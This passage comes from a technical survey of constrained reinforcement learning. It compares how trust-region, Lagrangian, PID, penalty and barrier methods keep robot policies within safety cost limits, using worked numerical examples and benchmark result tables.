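A controlled test would take comparatively little work, since the four rules differ by one line of code. It would change only that line and keep the multiplier, the rescaling of advantages and the KL check fixed. It would also need to vary the number of gradient steps per batch, because the rules are identical with one step and differ only once the ratios leave the clipping band. The test would need to track violations during training as well as final reward and final cost, because the double minimum's failure to correct a costly action lasts for only part of an update at a time and would show up first in those violations.

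## What does a trust region guarantee for each objective?

A trust region sets a limit on how much an update can change the policy, whereas clipping only discourages large changes. The update may choose any policy whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. For policies that close together, a theorem gives the same kind of bound on how far the true reward and the true cost can differ from the surrogates' predictions. Several later methods add extra caution for cost, but some apply it before the policy reaches the limit and others only afterwards.

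### One bound, used in both directions

To bound the surrogate's error, Achiam and colleagues start from an identity that has no error. If $\pi'$ is the new policy, the change in total cost is the old policy's cost advantage, averaged over the states and actions of the new one:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

All totals here are discounted. Training has no data from the new policy's states, so the surrogate $L_C(\pi')$ averages over the old policy's states instead. This substitution does little harm if the two policies choose similar actions, since they then visit similar states, or if the expected advantage is small everywhere. Achiam and colleagues combine both conditions in a bound on the error:

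$$E_C=\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big].$$

$D_{TV}(s)$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. If the robot used to drive straight with probability 0.5 and now does so with probability 0.6, swerving otherwise, the distance is 0.1. The factor $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. Reward has an error term $E_R$ of the same form, and the two bounds are

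$$J_R(\pi')\ \ge\ J_R(\pi)+\frac{L_R(\pi')}{1-\gamma}-E_R,\qquad J_C(\pi')\ \le\ J_C(\pi)+\frac{L_C(\pi')}{1-\gamma}+E_C.$$

The error lowers the reward estimate and raises the cost estimate, so each moves in its harmful direction.

An update could maximize the lower bound on reward while keeping the upper bound on cost within the limit. Starting from a safe policy, it would never reduce reward or break the limit, but its steps would be tiny. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the cost error can be as large as 1400 times the square root of the KL divergence. A policy with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25 could move by a KL divergence of only about 0.000013, even if the surrogate predicted no rise in cost. A common setting for $\delta$ is 0.01, which is almost 800 times as large.

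### What CPO keeps

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) therefore drops both error terms and relies on a fixed trust region:

$$\max_{\pi}\ L_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{L_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Reward and cost lose the same protection, but the update still maximizes reward and constrains cost. If the old policy's cost is 5 over the limit, the new policy's predicted cost must be at least 5 lower, whatever the effect on reward. The worst-case guarantee for reward then no longer holds, because its proof assumes that the old policy is a permitted choice, and a policy over the limit is not.

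To compute the update, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. The trust region becomes an ellipsoid, and the cost limit becomes a flat boundary that may cut through it. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the largest predicted fall in cost within the ellipsoid is 7. A policy with a cost of 30 can get back to 25 in one update and use the remaining freedom to increase reward. A policy with a cost of 40 can't get back to 25, so CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. In both cases, a line search then shortens the step if it breaks the constraints on the sampled data. CPO also calculates the weight on cost from scratch in every update, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier carries over from the previous one.

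A designer could put back the error term for cost alone, with a smaller coefficient. Adding 10 times the square root of the KL divergence to the predicted cost would lower the target for a full step at $\delta=0.01$ from 25 to 24, while a shorter step could go closer to the limit. Achiam and colleagues instead add a prediction of danger to the cost of each time step. In their tests, this almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the limit without it.

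### A guarantee of 140 above the limit

For the practical update, Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the second term is $0.1414\cdot0.99\cdot0.1/0.0001\approx140$. If the safety cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. Even a robot that was in a hazard at every step would satisfy the bound, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy at these settings.

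The bound is more informative about what happens as steps get smaller. Because $\epsilon_C$ depends on the new policy, it shrinks toward zero as that policy approaches the old one. Halving a step roughly halves both $\sqrt\delta$ and $\epsilon_C$, so the possible error falls to about a quarter while the predicted change falls only to about half. For small enough steps, the predicted change exceeds the possible error. This is a good reason to use surrogates, and to shorten steps when violations are serious, but not to trust a radius of 0.01 in particular. On this scaling, reducing the possible error from 140 to 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.00007.

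The bound also starts from the limit $d$ rather than the old policy's cost. Errors therefore don't add up across updates, because each update uses a new measurement of the current cost. This guarantee holds only while some policy in the trust region satisfies the predicted limit, so it doesn't cover the recovery steps.

CPO performed far better than its bound in the original experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe region. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. With the point mass, CPO's cost followed the limit almost exactly. A method with a moving multiplier and the same kind of trust region usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. With the four-legged robot, this method's cost spiked after about 350 iterations, when the robot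 learned to run. Most of the cost curves show the quantity the algorithms constrained, which includes the added danger term, so they don't directly count unsafe steps.

### A trust region that narrows near the limit

In CPO, the limit has no effect on an update until the step reaches it. A policy with a cost of 20 can move toward 25 as freely as if there were no limit, and a small error in the estimates can then take it over. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the limit into the measure of distance. Their method, C-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the method for reward alone that CPO also extends. It requires

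$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)+\eta\,D_B(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $D_B$ is a barrier and $\eta$ its weight. Let $m=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ be the margin that remains and $x$ the predicted change in cost. One choice of barrier is

$$D_B=-\ln\Big(1-\frac{x}{m}\Big)-\frac{x}{m}.$$

For a policy with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25, the margin is 5. A rise of 1 adds 0.02 to the distance, a rise of 2.5 adds 0.19, and a rise of 4 adds 0.81. At a rise of 5, the barrier is infinite. With $\eta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, no update can raise the predicted cost by more than about 13.5 percent of the margin, which is 0.68 at a cost of 20 and 0.14 at a cost of 24. The policy can keep approaching the limit without reaching it. Milosevic and colleagues use a different barrier in their experiments because it performed better. In the form used for updates, that barrier rises only to $m$ at the limit and is infinite beyond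 it.

To find a step, C-TRPO replaces the whole distance with a quadratic approximation. For the logarithmic barrier, the matrix $H$ that measures distance becomes

$$H+\frac{\eta}{m^2}\,b\,b^\top,$$

with $b$ again the gradient of cost. This squeezes the ellipsoid along the direction in which cost changes fastest, and squeezes it harder as the margin shrinks. Two features of the barrier are lost. The quadratic, $x^2/(2m^2)$, is only 0.5 at the limit, and it is the same for a rise in cost as for a fall. A method meant to resist increases in cost therefore resists reductions equally when it chooses a direction. A line search afterwards checks the step against the full barrier and shortens it if necessary, which restores the limit but can't change the direction.

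If the method knew every cost exactly and solved the original problem exactly, a robot that started safe would never have an unsafe policy. Milosevic and colleagues also prove this for the limiting case of infinitely small steps. In practice, the cost of a proposed policy is unknown until it has run, so the method uses the surrogate instead and estimates the margin from a sample of episodes. Suppose the limit is 25 and the true cost is 24.8, but the sampled episodes average 22. The computed margin is then 3, and the update can raise the cost by about 0.4, which exceeds the limit. The practical guarantee is therefore a worst-case bound like CPO's, but with a smaller radius because the barrier uses part of $\delta$ and leaves less for changing the policy.

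Once the measured cost exceeds the limit, the margin is negative and the barrier is undefined. C-TRPO then ignores reward and lowers cost, as CPO does, but it resumes ordinary updates only when cost is below a stricter threshold. In the experiments, this threshold was 80 percent of the limit, so a policy that exceeded the limit of 25 had to get its cost below 20.

Milosevic and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. Four tasks involve running below a speed limit and four involve navigation. They ran each task five times, for 10 million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the total amount by which the policies exceeded the cost limit during training.

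| Task | Summed excess, CPO | Summed excess, C-TRPO | Final cost, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed limit) | 1324 | 244 | 18.8 |
| Cheetah (speed limit) | 1142 | 105 | 20.0 |
| Humanoid (speed limit) | 117 | 186 | 12.2 |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 3568 | 1056 | 20.4 |
| Racecar in a circle | 2247 | 1466 | 21.7 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 2532 | 2460 | 29.6 |
| Point robot, push a box | 2701 | 2626 | 27.1 |
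| Car robot, press buttons | 6067 | 6300 | 36.8 |

On the ant and the cheetah, C-TRPO removed more than four fifths of the excess, and its final reward was within 1 percent of CPO's. On the last three tasks it made almost no difference during training, and the final policies were over the limit. Contact with hazards is a rarer and more erratic signal than speed, so the estimated margin is probably less reliable on those tasks. This is consistent with a separate test on the ant, where the excess grew as Milosevic and colleagues added more noise to the cost estimates. C-TRPO without the stricter threshold for ending recovery still had less excess than CPO with it, so the threshold doesn't account for all of the improvement.

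### Approach slowly, return at once

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, by the same three researchers, replaces the matrix calculations with ordinary gradient steps. Their method, C3PO, adds one term to PPO's loss:

$$\kappa\,\max\big\{0,\ \hat L_C-\min(m,\,w\,m)\big\}.$$

$\hat L_C$ is the predicted change in cost, clipped with the maximum, $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty, and $w$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, set here to 0.05. At a cost of 20, the margin is 5 and the penalty starts once the predicted rise exceeds 0.25. At a cost of 30, the margin is −5, so the smaller of −5 and −0.25 applies and the penalty lasts until the predicted fall reaches 5.

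C3PO therefore takes small steps toward the limit and large steps back from it, which avoids the drawback of using one small step size in both directions. With $w=1$, the term is the same as P3O's penalty. The term is defined on both sides of the limit, so C3PO needs no recovery phase and keeps reward in the objective throughout.

The paper also argues that caution during training can improve the final reward. A policy that reaches the cost limit early may get stuck there in a poor local optimum, while one that stays below it for longer has more room to find a better route. Results on the eight tasks above are mixed. C3PO earned more reward than C-TRPO at pushing a box (4.5 against 1.0), with a cost of 20.2. It also earned more at reaching goals (23.8 against 19.3), but its cost of 37.9 was well over the limit. On the cheetah it earned less (2458 against 2841) at a slightly higher cost (13.3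 against 12.1). It also earned less on the humanoid, where its cost was only 1.2, so the penalty may have kept the policy further from the limit than necessary.

### Three quarters of the best available reduction

The methods so far assume a positive cost limit. *SB-TRPO* aims for zero cost, where a barrier can't help because there is never any margin below the limit. A policy that chooses actions at random almost always has some small chance of an accident, so its cost is above zero and CPO may stay in recovery indefinitely without optimizing reward.

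SB-TRPO, which has no separate recovery phase, finds the largest cost reduction available within the trust region at each update and requires a fraction $\beta$ of it. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it chooses the one with the highest reward. For example, if the largest available reduction is 4 and $\beta=0.75$, the update must lower the cost by at least 3.

The practical version calculates two full-size steps, $\Delta_R$ for reward alone and $\Delta_C$ for cost alone, and mixes them:

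$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_R+\mu\,\Delta_C,$$

with $\mu$ as small as the required reduction allows. If the reward step leaves cost unchanged, $\mu$ is 0.75. If the reward step would raise cost by 2, $\mu$ has to be 5/6, since $\tfrac16\cdot2-\tfrac56\cdot4=-3$. If the reward step alone lowers cost by 3 or more, $\mu$ is 0.

The remaining reward depends on how much the two objectives conflict. Let $k$ be the reward step's increase in cost divided by the largest available cost reduction. If $\mu$ is above zero and both steps are taken at full size in the same trust region, the predicted change in reward is $1-\beta-k$ times the best possible gain. The table assumes a best gain of 2.

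| Effect of the reward step on cost | $\mu$ at $\beta=0.75$ | Cost change | Reward change | Reward change at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | −3 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 0 | 0.75 | −3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| +2 | 0.83 | −3 | −0.5 | −1 |

With $\beta=0.75$, reward improves when the objectives are unrelated or in mild conflict but falls when the conflict is sharp. This matches SB-TRPO's guarantee. Small enough steps always reduce cost if the cost gradient is not zero, but they are guaranteed not to reduce reward only if the cost step alone doesn't reduce it.

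Mixing also gains less reward than the trust region allows. In the middle row, solving the linear and quadratic approximations exactly would raise reward by $2\sqrt{1-0.75^2}\approx1.3$ instead of 0.5, for the same fall in cost. *SB-TRPO* uses the mixture because the exact solution is numerically fragile for large networks.

With $\beta=1$, the update must achieve the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. If the region contains policies with zero cost, the update maximizes reward among them, which is CPO's ordinary update. Otherwise, it minimizes cost, which is CPO's recovery step.

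A two-state example in the paper shows how this can stall. A robot can either stay in a safe room with no reward or enter a corridor, where it can take a careful action that earns reward or a careless one that may cause an accident. The best policy always enters and is always careful. But as long as the robot is sometimes careless, entering less often also lowers its cost, so every cost-minimizing update makes it enter somewhat less often. The probability of entering can therefore never rise. If the robot starts by entering half the time, its reward can never exceed half the maximum, even if it later becomes perfectly careful. With $\beta$ below 1, an update can use more of its step to make the robot careful and less to keep it out of the corridor.

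The paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates bring cost to its minimum for any $0 < \beta \le 1$. When $\beta$ is below 1, reward also converges to the best value achievable at that minimum cost. The proof assumes exact knowledge of reward and cost.

The experiments used seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, including the hardest versions of the navigation tasks. Each task had five runs of 20 million steps, with $\beta=0.75$ throughout.

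| Task | Reward | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% |
| Point, push a box | 0.43 | 8.0 | 79% |
| Car, push a box | 0.53 | 14 | 71% |
| Point, reach goals | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| Car, reach goals | 2.1 | 18 | 66% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 49 | 0.87 | 98% |

SB-TRPO came close to zero cost on three tasks but stayed far from it on the four with boxes or goals. When the point robot had to reach goals, about a third of episodes were unsafe, with about 56 unsafe steps each, which accounts for the whole average cost of 18. CPO, also trained with a limit of zero, had lower cost on six of the seven tasks but negative reward on five. Raising CPO's limit to 15 on the car's circle task lowered the share of safe episodes from 99 to 54 percent but raised the average reward, counting unsafe episodes as zero,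 from 0.96 to 8.3. The zero limit therefore seems to be what held reward back.

In theory, every $\beta$ below 1 leads to the same final policy quality. In the experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 produced more safe episodes but less reward, in a nearly linear trade-off. The right setting also depends on how the algorithm estimates advantages. In the task where a car reaches goals, estimating them with learned critics instead of observed totals lowered the share of safe episodes at $\beta=0.75$ from 66 to 40 percent. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 brought it back to 62 percent.

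SB-TRPO also stops being extra cautious once a policy has no measured cost, which is where C-TRPO's extra caution begins. At that point SB-TRPO's cost gradient is zero and the whole step goes to reward, however close the robot is driving to a hazard. In the circle task, policies that had nearly reached zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while. The SB-TRPO paper attributes this to the fact that the method doesn't measure distance from unsafe regions.

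### Treating the two gradients as equals

A designer can also try to reconcile the objectives without giving cost a fixed share of each step. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose this partly to avoid the oscillation of methods that switch between raising reward and lowering cost. Let $g_R$ be the direction that raises reward fastest and $g_C$ the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, the method averages them. If it is larger, the method first removes the conflicting part of each:

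$$g_R^+=g_R-\frac{g_R\cdot g_C}{|g_C|^2}\,g_C,\qquad g_C^+=g_C-\frac{g_C\cdot g_R}{|g_R|^2}\,g_R.$$

The corrected reward direction is perpendicular to $g_C$, so a small step along it leaves cost unchanged. Similarly, a small step along the corrected cost direction leaves reward unchanged. The average of the two corrected directions improves both objectives unless the original gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

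Gu and colleagues defend the projection by proving that it gives a longer combined gradient than plain averaging does when the objectives conflict. That length matters little if a trust region then rescales the step, and for two equally long gradients the projection doesn't change the direction at all. The projection matters more when the lengths differ. If the gradients are 120 degrees apart and the reward gradient is ten times as long as the cost gradient, the plain average would raise cost, while the projected gradient still lowers it, though only by about 8 percent of the best available reduction. The method keeps cost from rising but doesn't ensure that it falls at any particular rate. A slack setting lets the designer shift the emphasis toward safety.

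The drawback of equal treatment is clearest when a policy is well over its cost limit. The next table uses the sharp conflict from above, where the best reward step adds 2 to both reward and cost. It assumes equally long gradients, a round trust region, equal weights for the projected gradients, and accurate predictions at every step. The policy starts at a cost of 60 and has a limit of 25.

| Rule | Cost per update | Reward per update | Updates to return | Summed excess |
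|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | −4 | −1 | 9 | 171 |
| SB-TRPO, $\beta=0.75$ | −3 | −0.5 | 12 | 222 |
| Projected gradients | −2 | +1 | 18 | 324 |

Under these assumptions, projected gradients keep improving reward as the policy moves back within its cost limit, but the policy exceeds that limit for twice as many updates as with CPO's recovery step. That may be a good trade-off in a simulator. *SB-TRPO* does not test Gu and colleagues' method because that method's code was not public, so the paper's results don't show how large the difference is in practice.

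## How hard should training push back when cost exceeds its limit?

Unlike CPO, most methods keep the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) from one update to the next and adjust it slightly after each batch of experience. This is much simpler, but the weight reacts late. Making it react more strongly can cause the policy to overshoot, lowering cost further than the limit requires and reducing reward.

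### A weight that arrives late

After each batch, the ordinary method updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k+K_I\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big\},$$

where $K_I$ is the multiplier's learning rate. The weight therefore reflects the accumulated excess, not just the current one. Suppose that the pursuit of reward adds 10 to the robot's cost in each update, and that a weight of $\lambda$ takes off $20\lambda$. A weight of 0.5 would hold the cost steady. The limit is 25, $K_I$ is 0.05, and the weight starts at zero.

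| Update | Measured cost | New weight | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.25 | +5 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.75 | −5 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.00 | −10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.75 | −5 |

At the second update, the cost is over the limit, but the weight is only half of what would hold the cost steady. The weight peaks at the fourth update, when the cost is already falling. At the fifth, the cost is 5 below the limit and the weight is still 0.75, so the cost drops to 15. The cycle repeats every six updates. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 25, although half of the policies are over the limit.

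In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found such swings throughout training when a four-legged robot in Safety Gym had to press buttons. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They also point out that the convergence proofs for this method require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many policies that exceed the cost limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

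A higher learning rate shortens the delay but doesn't stop the swings. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $g=J_C-d$ the excess cost. For a continuous version of training with an equality constraint, the parameters follow

$$\ddot\theta+A\,\dot\theta+K_I\,g\,\nabla g=0,$$

where dots mark rates of change and $A$ depends on the curvature of reward and cost. This resembles a weight on a spring: the last term pulls the cost back to its limit, and $A$ acts as friction. Raising $K_I$ stiffens the spring but adds no friction. If $K_I$ doubles in the example, the cost swings between 20 and 30 every four updates instead of between 15 and 35 every six.

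### Adding friction

Stooke and colleagues' remedy comes from control engineering. The ordinary update is *integral* control, because it adds up past errors. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds a term for the current error and another for its rate of change. With $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$, Belouadah and colleagues give the rule as

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big\{0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I\sum_{t\le k}\Delta_t+K_D\max(0,\Delta_k-\Delta_{k-1})\Big\}.$$

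Suppose $K_P$ is 0.05 in the example, $K_D$ is zero, and the running sum can't fall below zero. The weight at the second update is then 0.5 instead of 0.25. The cost stays at 30 for one more update, then falls to 25 and stays there. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $K_P\nabla g\nabla g^\top$ to $A$, and this added term acts as friction in exactly the directions that change the cost.

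The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the excess accumulates. Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability. With $K_D$ also at 0.05, the weight in the example jumps to 1 at the second update. The cost drops to 20, the weight returns to zero, and the cost then alternates between 20 and 30 indefinitely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a multiplier that reacts slowly permits violations, while one that reacts aggressively makes the policy too cautious.

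On the button task, PID control damped the swings and kept the cost within its limit. Dai and colleagues later tested PID against an ordinary multiplier on eight tasks, and both methods met the average cost limit on all of them. PID earned more reward on three of the four running and circling tasks, but less on all four tasks with goals or buttons. When a simulated car had to reach goals, PID earned 15.5 and the ordinary multiplier earned 28.1. Dai and colleagues consider PID hard to use in practice because it is sensitive to its three settings.

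*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a newer controller, which estimates the combined disturbance to the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller, and the paper reports less oscillation than with either. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies multipliers that vary by state, which a neural network has to predict. According to the paper, such a network makes oscillation worse, partly because it can penalize safe states merely for being near hazards.

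### The floor at zero

The multiplier can't fall below zero, so the treatment of cost is already one-sided. A negative multiplier would reward the robot for entering hazards. Driving straight at a hazard has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 2, so at $\lambda=-0.25$ its combined advantage would be 1, twice its reward advantage.

The floor also keeps a period of low cost from delaying the response to later violations. Suppose the weight starts at zero, the robot spends 20 updates at a cost of 15, and the cost then rises to 35. With the floor, the weight stays at zero for those 20 updates and starts rising at the first violation. Without it, the weight would fall to −10 and take another 20 updates to get back to zero.

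Reward has no such mechanism. The CMDP sets no minimum reward, so nothing increases the weight on reward when the robot stops reaching goals.

While the ordinary multiplier is above zero, however, it falls as much for a cost of 20 as it rises for a cost of 30. A designer could make it rise twice as fast as it falls. Its rises and falls would then balance when the total excess is half the total shortfall, for example if half of the policies had a cost of 30 and half had a cost of 15. These costs average 22.5, so the faster rise acts as a stricter limit. How much stricter depends on how widely the cost fluctuates, and with no fluctuation the policy would still settle at the limit of 25. The derivative term in PID control is similarly one-sided, since it responds only when cost is rising.

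### A fixed penalty on the excess

P3O avoids the delay by replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed one. It subtracts $\kappa\max(0,g)$, a fixed multiple of the excess cost, which is zero when the policy is within the limit. In mixtures of the short route (reward 20, cost 50) and the long one (reward 10, no cost), each extra unit of cost brings 0.2 more reward. P3O's penalty can single out the best mixture, which a fixed penalty on all cost cannot do.

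With a penalty of $\kappa=0.5$ on the excess alone, a policy with a cost of 30 earns a reward of 16 and a penalty of 2.5, so it scores 13.5. A policy with a cost of 20 scores 14. The highest score is 15, at a cost of exactly 25. But if $\kappa$ is only 0.1, always taking the short route has the highest score, 17.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove in general that a finite $\kappa$ is enough. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the limit and $\lambda^*$ its multiplier, which is 0.2 for the two routes. If $\kappa\ge\lambda^*$, then every policy satisfies

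$$J_R-\kappa\max(0,g)\ \le\ J_R-\lambda^*\max(0,g)\ \le\ J_R-\lambda^*g\ \le\ J_R(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because $\kappa$ is at least as large as $\lambda^*$, and the second because $\max(0,g)$ is at least $g$. The last holds if $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian, $J_R-\lambda^*g$. Since $\pi^*$ has no penalty, no other policy can score higher.

The proof relies on the constrained optimum also maximizing the Lagrangian, which isn't guaranteed for the parameters of a neural network. The theorem also includes the case $\kappa=\lambda^*$, where ties can occur. At $\kappa=0.2$, always taking the short route also scores 15, so a designer needs a factor strictly larger than the multiplier.

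A finite factor is enough because the penalty has a sharp corner at the limit. A smooth penalty such as $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\max(0,g)^2$ has no slope there, so the policy always goes slightly over. For the two routes, the excess settles at $0.2/\kappa$, which shrinks as $\kappa$ grows but never reaches zero.

A very large $\kappa$ would satisfy the theorem, but P3O has to predict the new policy's excess from the old policy's data, and $\kappa$ multiplies any error in that prediction. If the prediction is off by 2, the objective is off by 1 at $\kappa=0.5$ and by 40 at $\kappa=20$, which is more than the reward on either route. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case error is proportional to $\kappa$, the number of constraints, and the square root of the KL divergence between the policies. One version of their method therefore starts with a smaller $\kappa$ and raises it at each gradient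 step up to a cap.

In the original experiments, a four-legged robot ran in a circle with a cost limit of 50. P3O reached a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the moving multiplier, reached 190 at a cost of 28. The moving multiplier was more cautious here, leaving almost half of the permitted cost unused.

### Keeping the multiplier and adding a penalty

A multiplier and a quadratic penalty can make up for each other's weaknesses. The multiplier supplies the lasting weight that a quadratic penalty lacks at the limit, and the penalty reacts while the multiplier is still catching up. Dai and colleagues combine them in augmented PPO (APPO), which gives cost an effective weight of

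$$\max\{0,\ \lambda+\sigma g\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the weight is 0.8 at a cost of 33, 0.4 at the limit of 25, 0.2 at a cost of 21, and zero at a cost of 17. An ordinary multiplier would stay at 0.4 at every cost, so APPO is more cautious above the limit and less cautious below it. Dai and colleagues describe APPO as letting the penalty warm up before a violation, which is accurate when the comparison is with having no penalty inside the limit.

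Dai and colleagues prove that a finite $\sigma$ is enough to preserve the solution of the constrained problem. Near that solution, cost still exceeds its limit by about $(\lambda^*-\lambda)/\sigma$. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.2 below $\lambda^*$, the excess is about 4 at $\sigma=0.05$ and 2 at $\sigma=0.1$. APPO raises $\sigma$ when violations exceed a threshold. Belouadah and colleagues object that $\sigma$ also sets how fast the multiplier changes, so a larger $\sigma$ can bring the oscillation back.

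### Why uniformly stronger correction can overshoot

Belouadah and colleagues' own method, CSPO, separates the two roles and adjusts the correction to how steeply cost responds to the policy's parameters. Its effective multiplier is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,w\,\max(0,g),\qquad w\approx\frac{1}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The formula comes from the smallest parameter change that would bring cost back to the limit if cost were linear, which is $-g\,\nabla g/\|\nabla g\|^2$. Noisy estimates make it risky to remove the whole excess at once, so $\alpha$ sets the fraction of it to aim to remove.

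Suppose the cost is 33, which is 8 above its limit, with $\lambda=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.3$. If the gradient has norm 2, the effective multiplier is $0.4+0.3\cdot8/4=1.0$. If the norm is 4, the multiplier is $0.4+0.3\cdot8/16=0.55$. The steeper region gets a smaller weight because each unit of weight reduces the cost more there.

For one gradient step of size 1, ignoring reward, the predicted fall in cost is the weight times the squared norm of the cost gradient. In the flatter region, a weight of 1.0 lowers the cost by 4, to 29. In the steeper region, a weight of 0.55 lowers it by 8.8, to 24.2, whereas a weight of 1.0 would lower it by 16, to 17. Raising the weight everywhere to speed up recovery in flat regions therefore causes overshooting in steep ones. The added correction is meant to lower the cost by 2.4 in both regions. In training, the two reductions are only approximately equal because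 the optimizer rescales the gradients and the policy takes many steps.

The correction is zero when cost is within its limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. Cost is certain to fall only when it exceeds the limit by more than roughly a constant divided by $\alpha$, where the constant bounds how strongly the pursuit of reward can push cost up. Smaller violations may persist until the ordinary multiplier corrects them.

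Belouadah and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$ with the point robot that has to reach goals. Larger values brought the cost back within its limit sooner but suppressed reward for a while. For their main experiments, they chose 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running, where they expected sudden, large violations.

They also tried setting $\alpha$ to the excess divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. For a limit of 25, an excess of 8 gives 0.32, and an excess of 25 or more gives 1. This was about as safe as using a fixed value but didn't consistently earn more reward. It may be the better default for someone who doesn't know how large the violations will be.

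CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave CSPO similar results, but 0.1 made it too cautious early on and lowered its reward.

The correction depends on a good estimate of the gradient, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that the estimate may be noisy when costs are rare. The error is likely to make training less safe, because random noise tends to increase the measured norm, which makes a flat region look steep and the multiplier too small. If noise adds 12 to a true squared norm of 4, the effective multiplier in the example is 0.55 instead of 1.0. CSPO smooths $w$ over time, which makes it steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

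### Pushing back before the limit

P3O's penalty and CSPO's correction start only when the measured or predicted cost exceeds the limit. A barrier starts earlier and grows as the margin below the limit, $m=d-J_C$, shrinks. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds $\tfrac1t\ln m$ to the reward objective, which gives cost an effective weight of $1/(tm)$. C-TRPO puts a barrier into the trust region rather than the objective.

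IPO's barrier always stops the policy short of the limit. For the two routes, it stops where its weight equals the 0.2 reward gained per unit of cost. With $t=1$, the margin is 5, so the policy has a cost of 20 and gives up 1 point of reward. With $t=5$, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.2. These losses equal the general bound of $1/t$ that Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) prove for IPO in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*. A larger $t$ gives up less reward, but the barrier stays weak until the policy is very close to the limit. IPO also needs a policy that starts within the limit, because the logarithm is undefined outside it.

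*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by extending the barrier as a straight line. The effective weight is $1/(\tau m)$ until the margin $m$ falls to $1/\tau^2$, then stays at $\tau$, even beyond the limit. With $\tau=2$, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 5, 0.5 at a margin of 1, and 2 at any margin of 0.25 or less. Past the limit, this is a fixed penalty like P3O's, so $\tau$ has to exceed the optimal multiplier for the same reason $\kappa$ does.

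Yang and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods, by contrast, apply no penalty within the limit. This is true only while the multiplier is zero. In the five-update example, the weight is 0.75 when the cost is back down to 20. An ordinary multiplier acts below the limit after a violation, but it may not act before the first one.

They tested their method on four simulated robots with speed limits, running each six times. They set each cost limit at half the cost an unconstrained robot incurred. The table gives the final reward, then the final cost.

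| Task | Cost limit | IPO | TRPO with a multiplier | Extended barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1096 / 247 | 1307 / 259 | 1342 / 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 3138 / 344 | 2785 / 295 | 3572 / 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3966 / 505 | 3444 / 467 | 3752 / 449 |
| Cheetah | 450 | 3835 / 476 | 3303 / 515 | 3747 / 432 |

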